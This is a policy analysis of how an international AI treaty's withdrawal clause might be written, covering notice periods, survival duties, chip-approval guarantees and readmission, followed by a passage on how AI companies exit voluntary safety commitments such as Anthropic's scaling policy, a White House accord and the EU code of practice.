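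There may be no charge that stops the opportunist from leaving without also keeping the doubter from joining. If rivals needed eighteen months to respond, the opportunist would gain about 15, and any charge large enough to stop it would keep the doubter out of the agreement. A quick response therefore deters departures and also lets drafters offer doubtful states a lower exit charge. Somebody must be able to collect the charge, so it would probably have to be a deposit or a benefit that the other members could withhold.

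### What negotiators have chosen

Most treaties allow exit in some form. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found withdrawal provisions in 70% of a sample of international agreements and escape clauses in 19%. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal provision, no escape clause and no limited duration. Koremenos argues that details such as notice periods or a need for approval keep members from using these provisions opportunistically, so the provisions don't simply soften a treaty.

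Those details seem to be stricter where the temptation to cheat is greater. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental. According to Peacock and colleagues' summary, longer notice periods were more likely where members had an incentive to break the rules. This fits the second toy example, but it is evidence of what negotiators thought would work, and they may have been wrong.

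Peacock and colleagues come closest to testing whether a hard exit keeps states from joining. They collected 619 environmental treaties signed between 1994 and 2014. About 34% required exactly twelve months' notice, just over a quarter required less, and about 36% had no notice period. Only about 2%, roughly a dozen treaties, required more than twelve months.

The study gives drafters little reason to expect that strict exit terms will attract members. From 2004 to 2014, a state's odds of signing were about ten times higher for treaties that required more than twelve months' notice of withdrawal than for treaties that required exactly twelve. Treaties with shorter notice did worse than the twelve-month ones. This could mean that states liked knowing that others couldn't leave quickly, but in the data for 1994 to 2004, long notice went with fewer signatures. There were also so few long-notice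 treaties that a handful of popular ones could have produced the 2004 to 2014 result.

It does give them some reason not to fear a moderately strict clause. Other features seem to have put states off more. The odds of signing were about 85% lower if a treaty provided for sanctions or could be revoked in response to non-compliance. The odds roughly doubled with each step on a three-point scale of flexibility within the treaty, which covers reservations, exceptions and the ability to modify it later. States were also more likely to sign if they had already accepted the same notice period in other treaties. A government that had signed four such treaties had about twice the odds of signing as a government that had signed one.

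### Whom negotiators bind most tightly

Bilateral investment treaties offer a larger sample, and they cover the same subject but differ in their exit terms. They protect companies from one country that invest in the other, usually by letting them bring claims against the host government. Huikuri and Shim coded the exit terms of 2,536 of these treaties by hand and sorted 2,519 by type of clause. Of those, 78 could be ended at any time and 1,235 at any time after an initial term. Another 884 could be ended only during a set window, often in the last months of a term, and renewed automatically if both governments missed it. A treaty between Oman and the Belgium–Luxembourg union renews for another twenty years if the window is missed.

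For each treaty, Huikuri and Shim calculated an effective commitment period. This is how long the obligations would last if a government decided to leave the day after ratifying:

*initial term + notice period + survival clause*

A survival clause keeps some obligations in force after a state leaves, which in these treaties are obligations towards existing investments. A treaty with a ten-year initial term, one year's notice and a ten-year survival clause therefore has an effective commitment period of 21 years. If the government could give notice at any time, the initial term would not count and the total would be 11 years. The periods ranged from six months to 51 years. The measure understates how binding treaties are when they restrict exit to set windows, because it assumes that the government uses the first one.

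The country that invests more abroad usually has more say over the text. Strict exit terms would bind the government that hosts its companies, but they would also bind its own future governments, which may want to regulate foreign investors at home. Huikuri and Shim expected democracies to feel this conflict most, because their governments change more often and answer to voters. They predicted that a democratic investor country would accept strict terms when its partner was an autocracy, whose promises it trusted less, and would otherwise prefer an easier exit.

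The data fit the prediction. Democratic investor countries had longer commitment periods with autocratic partners than with democratic ones, while autocratic investor countries made no clear distinction. The difference is modest. On a ten-point scale of democracy, the main estimate implies that a fully democratic investor country would have a commitment period about 2.7 years longer with a complete autocracy than with a full democracy.

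That estimate uses only 1,287 of the treaties and treats the country with the larger economy in each pair as the investor. To account for pairs that never signed a treaty, perhaps because they couldn't agree on exit terms, Huikuri and Shim predict which pairs would sign, using the investor country's wealth and the number of new treaties the host's neighbours were signing. This works only if the neighbours' treaties affect whether a host signs but not how strict a clause it accepts. Huikuri and Shim consider that plausible, but a government competing with its neighbours for investment might well accept a stricter exit clause too.

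The study also counts 176 unilateral terminations between 1995 and 2021. India ended 75 treaties, Ecuador 25 and Indonesia 21, together more than two-thirds of the total. The main analysis examines why clauses differ and does not test whether strict ones prevent departures. A version of the study appeared in a journal as *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability* (Huikuri and Shim 2025).

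In AI, the nearest equivalent to the investor country would be a state that has leading laboratories or controls advanced chips. If the pattern held, the United States would press for a stricter exit clause with China than with Japan, which would also bind future American presidents more tightly. Huikuri and Shim expect similar behaviour in trade and environmental treaties but not in security alliances, where they think public preferences change less. An AI treaty could resemble either group, depending on whether voters come to see AI mainly as an economic matter or as a threat.

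### The threat to leave as bargaining power

An exit clause affects even members who never use it. Suppose an agreement's current rules give a strong member and a weak one benefits worth 10 each. If the strong member left, it would get 12 and the weak one would get 1. A right to leave therefore lets the strong member demand new rules that give it at least 12, and the weak member is better off accepting any that leave it more than 1. If a penalty for leaving reduced the strong member's 12 to 9, it would do better by staying under the current rules, and the weak member could refuse the demand without expecting it to leave.

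The weak member has the same legal right to leave, but nobody would believe its threat to swap 10 for 1. An equal exit right therefore gives the strong member more say and the weak member less. In an AI agreement, the strong member might demand a higher limit on training compute or fewer inspections. Meeting that demand would expose weaker members to more risk from AI, along with countries outside the agreement that had no part in the bargain.

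Joseph Weiler, a scholar of European law, described the opposite case in *The Transformation of Europe* (1991). As it became harder for member governments to stay in the Community while ignoring rules they disliked, they insisted on more control over new rules, including the ability to veto them. Ignoring rules had been a form of exit in Hirschman's terms, and losing that option led governments to demand more voice.

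The political scientist Jonathan Slapin distinguishes voice, exit and exclusion in *Exit, Voice, and Cooperation* (2009). In exclusion, the other members force a reluctant state to accept a change by threatening to expel it. In a book on the veto in the European Union, Slapin argues that a veto gives a state meaningful power only when leaving is hard. If the other members could easily leave and start again without the objector, they would not need to make concessions to win its consent. Small European states have been able to use their vetoes against much larger neighbours partly because no member could easily leave.

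A drafter who wants to protect small states in an AI agreement therefore can't rely on a veto. If the major powers can leave easily, they can move their cooperation to a new body and offer the small states membership on worse terms, much as the United States and the European Communities did when they left the old GATT for the World Trade Organization.

*How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, argues that exit clauses help weaker states. A legal right to leave makes their threats to leave more credible, which gives them more bargaining power than they would have if leaving meant breaking the law. This is true of a weak state that could manage outside the agreement and has something the other members want, such as the minerals that may have protected Kazakhstan. The right adds little bargaining power for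 a state that rents all its computing power.

Weaker states may also have to leave an agreement before their partners will renegotiate it. According to Huikuri's *Terminating to Renegotiate*, powerful governments can often simply demand that an investment treaty be renegotiated. Others may struggle to persuade their partners, so they may end a treaty to start talks on a new one. This is risky, because the partner may decline to talk.

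Drafters can reduce a strong member's advantage without forbidding it to leave. The strength of its threat to leave depends on how well it would do outside the agreement, which depends partly on how quickly the other members could respond. If they kept enough chips and electrical power in reserve to catch up within a few months, the strong member would gain less by leaving, and the others could more safely refuse its demands.

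## Writing the withdrawal clause and planning for a departure

Once drafters have decided roughly how hard it should be to leave, they have to write a clause that covers the grounds for leaving, who judges those grounds, how soon a member may leave, how much notice it must give, what it owes before and after leaving, and how it can rejoin.

Drafters of arms treaties often start from the supreme-interests clause in Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member may leave "if it decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and identify those events.

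### The grounds and who judges them

*The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) traces most of this wording to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. That treaty's negotiators discussed three grounds for leaving: a member broke the treaty, a non-member's nuclear explosion threatened a member's security, or nobody could trace an explosion. The Soviet Union did not want to single out countries such as China, and the phrase about extraordinary events covered all three cases without naming anyone.

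An AI treaty would face similar cases. A member might secretly train a model above the limit, a non-member might come close to superintelligence, or a dangerous system might appear online with no sign of who built it. General wording covers all of these, along with events that drafters have not foreseen. It also allows withdrawal on grounds that have little to do with the treaty's subject. For example, Dean Rusk, then US Secretary of State, mentioned the break-up of NATO as a possible reason for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

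Several governments wanted different wording. Egypt thought a state should be able to leave only if someone had broken the treaty or supplied nuclear weapons to another country. Nigeria wanted to add cases where a neighbour's refusal to join threatened the regional balance of power. Brazil wanted to include circumstances that "may arise", so that a state could leave before the harm occurred. Brazil's point matters more for AI, because a member might want to leave when an outsider orders the chips for a training run, well before the run begins. Under the existing wording, the member would probably just declare the order an extraordinary event.

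The words "if it decides" in the NPT's withdrawal clause leave the judgement to the departing state. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Security Council may review a state's reasons but may not veto its departure. *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT* argues that the right still has limits, since the Council can act against a withdrawal that threatens international peace. But the United States and China can each veto any such action, so in an AI treaty this check would restrain only less important states.

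A drafter could instead let a court or the other members decide whether the grounds are good enough. A member that feared a rival was months from superintelligence might then spend those months waiting for a verdict. If the others could refuse, the member could only request to leave. It seems better to let the member decide but require it to show its evidence, in confidence if the evidence comes from spies. A technical body would then publish an assessment before the notice period ends. The assessment would help the other members tell an emergency from a pretext, but it would not stop anyone from leaving.

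*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed AI proposal and contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Article XV copies the supreme-interests wording but omits the duty to give reasons, and a departing member would notify only the treaty's own technical body. Restoring the duty would place little burden on honest members.

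### Attempts to tighten Article X

Governments have tried for two decades to make Article X, the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), stricter without amending it. They began after North Korea's disputed departure, when the Security Council "did nothing", according to Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*. In 2005 the European Union asked for the consequences of withdrawal to be clarified. Scoop's *NPT Cluster 3* reports that the United States agreed in 2014 that members should discourage withdrawal, but did not want to change Article X or each state's right to judge its own supreme interests.

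The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve states that includes Japan, Germany and Nigeria, has made the fullest list of proposals. Its *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal* (2022) would treat a notice as invalid unless the state had met every requirement, including giving a concrete explanation of the events behind its decision. Nuclear material and equipment that a state acquired as a member would stay under inspection after it left. Exporters would write contracts that let them demand their equipment back.

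The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) repeated the last two ideas. They remain proposals because that conference ended in May deadlocked over Iran (Goodman, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026). By October Iran was weighing whether to stay in the treaty, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026).

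Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the international nuclear inspectorate's safeguards work when North Korea left, proposed another route in 2020. Ford recounts that Goldschmidt wanted the Security Council to adopt a general, binding resolution in advance, giving inspectors wider powers over any state found to be breaking the rules. The Council would then not have to agree on a response during a crisis, with that state's allies taking part in the discussion.

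An AI treaty's drafters should therefore put the consequences of leaving into the original text, because any member that might want to leave has a reason to block later attempts to add them. The right to reclaim equipment is an exception, because a government that licenses chip exports could make it a condition of each sale without asking the treaty's other members.

### A minimum stay

Some treaties require no grounds for withdrawal but make members wait. UNEP's *Output text of the Legal Drafting Group* (2025), from the negotiations on a plastics treaty, lets a member withdraw for any reason once the treaty has bound it for three years. Withdrawal then takes another year, so a member can leave after four years at the earliest.

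Over four years, the American lead over China in AI, which Finke puts at seven months, could change hands several times. A drafter could combine the two kinds of clause by barring ordinary exits for the first three years but allowing an emergency exit from the first day. The minimum stay would then bind a government that had merely changed its mind, without trapping one in danger. This works only if somebody other than the departing state checks that the emergency is real, since otherwise any state could claim an emergency to leave early.

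Neither of the two main AI proposals has a minimum stay. The clauses compare as follows:

| Clause | Grounds | Minimum stay | Notice | Special duties for a leaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Extraordinary events, with reasons | None | 3 months | None |
| UNEP plastics draft | None needed | 3 years | 12 months | None |
| Scher and colleagues | Extraordinary events, no reasons required | None | 12 months | Give up large chip clusters and cooperate with certification |
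| Finke | Extraordinary events | None | 4 months | None |

### How much notice

Scher and colleagues chose a twelve-month notice period to allow ample time to make sure the departing state could not build dangerous AI. They cite the Outer Space Treaty, which also requires one year's notice, as a precedent.

Finke considers an emergency in which an outsider that used to be far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The members need to be free of the treaty in time to stay ahead. According to figures Finke uses from the research group Epoch AI, the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes twelve months, and the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four. Finke therefore recommends four months, which is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that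 Koremenos and Nau studied.

A short notice period protects a member that must leave because of an outsider, while a long one protects the members that stay from the one that leaves. Each aim sets a limit:

*longest useful notice = outsider's construction time − time taken to detect it*

*shortest safe notice = remaining members' construction time − lead they can tolerate*

Suppose an outsider needs twelve months to build a training site and the members discover it after one month. The longest useful notice period is then eleven months. With a longer one, the outsider would start training before a member that gave notice on the day of discovery was free of the agreement.

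Suppose a member leaves to get ahead, and the others start building on the day it gives notice. If they need twelve months and could tolerate being three months behind, the shortest safe notice period is nine months, which limits the leaver's head start to three.

If everyone builds at the same speed, faster construction lowers both limits equally. Whether any notice period can satisfy both then depends only on detection. The members must be able to discover an outsider's data centre within the lead they could tolerate. With a tolerable lead of three months, the limits are:

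| Construction time | Detection time | Shortest safe notice | Longest useful notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 month | 9 months | 11 months |
| 12 months | 5 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 4 months | 1 month | 1 month | 3 months |
| 4 months | 5 months | 1 month | None, because the outsider has already finished |

In the second row no single period works, because nine months is too long for the emergency and seven is too short for the opportunist. Finke's four-month notice period leaves no time for detection. If the outsider builds in four months and the members need one month to notice it, the notice period should be three months at most. Four months would also do little to protect the remaining members if they needed a year to build. Finke acknowledges that construction may get faster, and that the calculation would change if members could reliably predict or prevent an outsider's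 build-up.

Having two notice periods is one way to resolve the conflict. A member could leave on a month's notice if the technical body confirmed that an outsider was building, and on at least nine months' notice otherwise. Better detection gives the members more time and makes the confirmation quicker.

The calculation also assumes that the leaver may prepare during its notice period. If the clause forbade building during that time, a member without a spare data centre could start only after its release, and the outsider would finish first. The leading powers, by contrast, already have enormous data centres running existing models, and could switch many of those chips to training on the day their withdrawal took effect. Notice gives the other members little protection against such a state unless they also have chips ready. Having chips ready is the early response that changed the result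 in the earlier model of notice and temptation.

### Leaving the clause out

Finke would drop the clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, because the emergency that justified it would not exist and past clauses have caused disputes.

But members might have other reasons to leave, such as discovering that another member was cheating or that the treaty's governing body was abusing its powers. A capable outsider might also appear ten years later, when the members could add a withdrawal clause only if they agreed on one. Finke suggests that a non-member's catching up might count as a fundamental change of circumstances. The lack of a withdrawal clause might help that argument slightly by suggesting that nobody had foreseen a capable outsider, but the argument would probably still fail because the limit on training would be no harder to obey than before. A clause that allows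 withdrawal only when the technical body finds a capable outsider or a serious violation would meet most of Finke's concern and leave less to dispute.

### Duties during the notice period

The clause should make clear that a departing state must keep admitting inspectors until the last day of its notice period, because a state that is about to leave has more reason than usual to hide something. It should also require a state that cancels or suspends its notice to serve the full period if it later decides to leave. That would prevent a repeat of North Korea's claim that it had only one day left to serve.

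Article XV requires much more. During the twelve months, the departing state must cooperate with the technical body and the treaty's leading members while they certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI. It must send the chips in every "covered chip cluster" (any with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips) to a place the treaty's Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. It must do the same with advanced chipmaking equipment.

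The limit of sixteen H100s is low. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Kazakhstan, for example, would almost certainly have to give up both of its national supercomputers.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond anything they found in earlier withdrawal clauses. Article XV does not make withdrawal depend on certification, so a state that stalled for twelve months could argue that it was free anyway. The drafter could delay release until certification is complete, but then the certifiers could keep the state in the treaty by never finishing. A deadline for the certifiers, with an independent arbitrator to settle disputes, would limit both kinds of abuse.

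The Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, decides by consensus. Article XV does not suspend a departing member's vote, so if China gave notice of withdrawal, it could refuse to approve any destination for its own chips. A clause removing a member's vote on its own departure would close this gap, but the United States would then decide alone.

Inspectors also cannot remove what engineers know. A state that gave up its chips would keep its researchers and their methods, and could resume AI development if it found new hardware. Certification is therefore good evidence of what a state can do when it leaves, but weaker evidence of what it will be able to do five years later.

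### Duties that survive

The best-known survival clause is in the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy and lets investors bring claims against governments. A withdrawal takes effect one year after notice, and investments that exist on that date keep their protection for another twenty years. If a state gave notice on 1 January 2027, those investors could rely on the treaty until January 2048.

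More than ten members have left the Energy Charter Treaty or announced that they will, among them the European Union, Germany and the United Kingdom, because they believe it obstructs the phasing out of fossil fuels, according to IISD's *Energy Charter Treaty survival clause* (2024). The survival clause still exposes them to claims. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Withdrawing from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2022) describes how the oil company Rockhopper brought a case against Italy over a ban on offshore drilling after Italy had left. Investments made during the notice year also receive the full twenty years of protection. A government could escape the clause by pleading changed circumstances only in exceptional cases, according to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Sunset clause article 47 of the ECT in relation to article 62*.

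The purpose is to protect people who relied on the treaty when they spent their money. Members of an AI agreement would rely on it in similar ways. A member might have let inspectors into its data centres, or sold chips to another member on condition that they stayed under monitoring. A state that leaves could therefore reasonably be required to keep protecting secrets learned through inspections, and to keep any chips it obtained through the agreement open to inspection. The nuclear proposals to keep equipment under safeguards follow the same logic.

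A limit on training itself is much harder to justify if it survives withdrawal, because a state that had left would still have to obey the main rule for twenty years but would no longer have a vote. The drafter should attach surviving duties to things the state received as a member, and set their length by how long those things stay useful. Twenty years may suit a power station but is far too long for chips, which wear out and are overtaken by newer ones within a few years. A duty attached to particular chips therefore fades on its own.

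Article XV in effect contains a survival clause with no end date. A state that has left can still face what the draft calls Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These can include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, Article XII allows them only as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions and visa bans. They must be proportionate and stop once the threat has gone. The attacker must publish its reasons and may not annex territory.

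The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, so the United States and China would often be judging themselves. Another version of the draft, on the website of a book about superintelligence, would also require the Council to report to a conference of all the members (If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*). That would be a modest improvement, though a state that had left would have no seat there either. It is also doubtful whether joining a treaty can make a later attack lawful, because the UN Charter generally forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and it overrides other treaties.

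### Hardware and third countries as guarantees

The remaining members may want a guarantee that does not depend on the departing member's cooperation. Scher and colleagues describe several such guarantees that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's large chip clusters. All new chips could need regular approval from several members to keep running. Or members could place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left.

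Suppose a treaty has five members, and each chip needs approval from four of them every ninety days. If one member leaves and two others withhold approval, the departing member's chips stop working within ninety days. Requiring approval from all five would give every member a veto over the others' computing. If the drafter wants departures to be reversible, approvals are better than a permanent shutoff, because the members can approve the chips again when the state returns.

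Aarne and Petrie describe a related arrangement in which chips carry agreed rules, such as a limit on training, and accept new rules only when all or most of the members sign them. If a state announced its departure, its existing chips would remain bound by the rules. To leave in practice, it would have to make new chips without them, which would take time and give the other members a chance to react. This delay would work like a notice period that the departing state could not shorten. No country can currently make frontier chips entirely on its own, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that members could deliberately keep it that way.

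These arrangements would greatly reduce the danger of a sudden exit. If the remaining members can stop a leaver's chips from running, they no longer need months to build a response, and the shortest safe notice period falls to almost nothing. But the arrangements also let members coerce one another even before anyone leaves. Aarne and Petrie count this as an advantage, since a state that was falling behind could use its veto to make the leading state slow down or share technology. But a state could also use its veto in a dispute over tariffs. The treaty should therefore list the cases in which a member may withhold approval, and give the affected state a quick way to challenge it.

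A third country that hosts the data centres holds similar power. It might favour whichever side offers it more, come under pressure from a neighbour, or want to leave the treaty too. Spreading the sites over several hosts would reduce the harm any one of them could do. The members would also need to agree in advance what a host must do when it receives a notice of withdrawal, or the host would have to choose sides within days.

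All these guarantees are most burdensome for states that cannot make chips. A major chip producer could eventually rebuild its hardware outside the agreement, but a state that bought all its hardware from other members could not, even with a generous withdrawal clause.

### Coming back

States often return to agreements they have left, so the withdrawal clause should include terms for readmission. Article XV has none. Easy readmission lets a new government quickly reverse its predecessor's withdrawal, as the United States did under the Paris Agreement.

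Allowing states to rejoin an AI agreement also creates a loophole. A state could leave, train a model above the limit, then rejoin a year later and keep the model. Iceland set a mild precedent when it rejoined the whaling convention with a reservation against the ban on commercial whaling, which it had disliked before it left.

A state that rejoins an AI treaty should have to declare what it trained while it was outside and put any model above the limit under the treaty's control. It should not be allowed to add new reservations. If it can show that it trained nothing forbidden, the other members have little reason to make it wait to rejoin. A state that had destroyed its chips on leaving would need some way to get computing power again, or it would have no reason to come back.

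### Whether a right to leave without AI is a right at all

Critics can fairly object that Article XV grants an exit right in name only. Treaty members may keep running existing AI models in large, monitored data centres, while a state that leaves may not. That state escapes the inspectors and the research rules on paper, but it loses nearly all its large-scale computing and risks attack if it tries to build what the treaty forbids. On AI, it ends up worse off than if it had stayed. Hardly any government would use such a right, so it would do little to reassure a government deciding whether to join.

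The clause is least useful in Finke's emergency. A member that feared an outsider's progress would have to give up its chips before it could leave the agreement, and would then face the outsider without them.

Scher and colleagues reply that an easy exit would defeat the treaty. If one country left and raced towards superintelligence, others might follow, so there have to be barriers to leaving. They also argue that certification makes force less likely, because the other members have less reason to attack a state they know has no large chip clusters. They would stop the outsider with sanctions first, and with force if necessary. They think a member gains nothing by building superintelligence first, since it would probably kill everyone no matter who built it.

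The disagreement with Finke is therefore about how dangerous it is to build superintelligence. If whoever builds it loses control of it, the right to race that Article XV takes away is worthless. If a careful country could build it safely, or if being second to a hostile power is nearly as bad as extinction, Article XV takes away members' best protection. A government that is unsure which is true has reason to hesitate before signing.

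The reply is convincing for the United States and China, since either could restart the race alone. But the clause is also hardest to enforce against them. Nobody could make a nuclear power hand over its data centres, and Scher and colleagues themselves point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea. A great power that wanted to leave would probably ignore Article XV and keep its chips. Its breach would at least be obvious, which would help the others react quickly.

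For most other countries the demand looks excessive. A state with one or two supercomputers and no frontier laboratory could not restart the race by itself, though its chips might help someone else do so. The treaty could let such a state keep its chips after leaving, as long as it let inspectors confirm that it was running only permitted models. The state would lose its vote but keep the AI its hospitals and companies use. It would have to surrender the chips only if it shut the inspectors out. But inspectors would have to watch more sites in countries that had left the treaty, and one of those countries might expel them at a bad moment.

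## Handling firms that leave or refuse to join

A treaty's withdrawal clause rarely covers the companies that train most frontier models. A company has five main ways to get out of AI rules. Roughly from least to most expensive, it can rewrite its own promise, leave or decline a voluntary code, withhold a product from a market, move its operations abroad, or stop building frontier AI. Drafters need to know which obligations would still apply in each case.

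### Rewriting its own promise

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and required stricter safeguards at each one. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026.

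Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as its main reason against pausing alone. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. It also thought that no company could meet some of the highest security standards alone, and that governments were not inclined to regulate.

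In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. They also point out that the promise was never unconditional. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version widened this to any case where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

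Many people had nevertheless understood the promise as binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but came to think it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that the eleven other companies with similar frameworks will weaken them without becoming more transparent in return.

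Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals advanced. Like the Baltic states with the landmine convention, it withdrew before keeping its promise could put it at a disadvantage. Withdrawing early is more honest than breaking the promise during a crisis, but it means nobody will learn whether Anthropic would have kept it.

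Anthropic still promises to keep its existing safeguards and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if every competitor at that level has stronger safety measures. Anthropic judges for itself whether either condition applies, much as a state does under a supreme-interests clause.

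The law gives such promises limited force. A law firm's memo, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), argued that the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could enforce the safeguards that companies had promised the Biden administration in July 2023. The argument is strongest against a company that secretly ignores a promise still on its website, since one that openly replaces the promise before changing its behaviour is much less likely to be deceiving anyone. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but they may change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within thirty days.

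### Leaving the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed an accord with President Trump. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Each promised four layers of control, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

1. controls that monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, such as hacking
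2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The terms Webindia123 reports include no duration, penalty or procedure for leaving, so a company could presumably announce that it was leaving or just stop complying.

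The accord may also contain little that is new. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard centre on technology and society, told them that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

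Deadlines set later made the promises easier to check. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that in early December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January. Each will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by then. Outsiders could notice if a company had no auditor in January, but they would find it much harder to tell if an auditor was doing little.

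A company might stay in the accord mainly to avoid offending the government. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a separate "voluntary framework" has in effect given Trump a licensing system for frontier models, with a say over when companies may release them. The White House hasn't published the framework, so this claim is hard to verify. If the claim is right, a company that left the accord could reasonably fear that the government would delay its next release.

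The evidence is clearer that refusing the government can lose a firm business. Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, recounts how the Pentagon demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered military contractors to stop doing business with it. Anthropic said it would go to court. The government was using its power to weaken a company's safeguards, and a government could also weaken an accord that depends on its support whenever it wanted to.

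### Declining the EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it helps providers comply with a binding law, the AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code, which covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha among the first 26 signatories. Anthropic also signed, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

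A provider that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI only signals its intention to follow it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The law firm Paul Weiss adds that the code creates no legally binding obligations of its own. A signatory that left would lose the lighter administrative burden and greater legal certainty described by Andrews, a reporter for a privacy professionals' association. It would have to show by other means that it complied with the AI Act, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's. The Commission has warned providers outside the code to expect more requests for information. It may also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

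The duties in the Act would stay the same. Providers must document their models and have a policy on copyright, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports. (For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts a year later.)

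The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Signatories are not immune, and in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

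A company therefore gains very little by refusing the code. For anyone who expects some companies to refuse, this arrangement seems better than the White House accord, because a company that refuses still has the same underlying duty and only has to prove compliance in a different way.

### Withholding a product from a market

A company that objects to the law itself can keep a product out of the market. Several have done this in Europe, usually for a few months:

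| Product | What happened | Law the company or regulators were concerned with |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Opened in the US and UK in March 2023 and in the EU that July | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached American iPhones in October 2024 and EU iPhones the next spring | Competition |
| Meta AI assistant | Meta postponed the EU launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | Data protection |
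| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | Meta's 2024 licence excluded EU companies and residents | Meta called EU regulation unpredictable |

None of these companies cited the AI Act as its main reason, so the cases are weak evidence of how companies will react to it. They do show that companies can treat Europe differently from the rest of the world.

Firms that have threatened to leave altogether have mostly stayed. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened an office in Dublin and signed the code. Meta warned investors in early 2022 that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe over a dispute about data transfers, but it never did.

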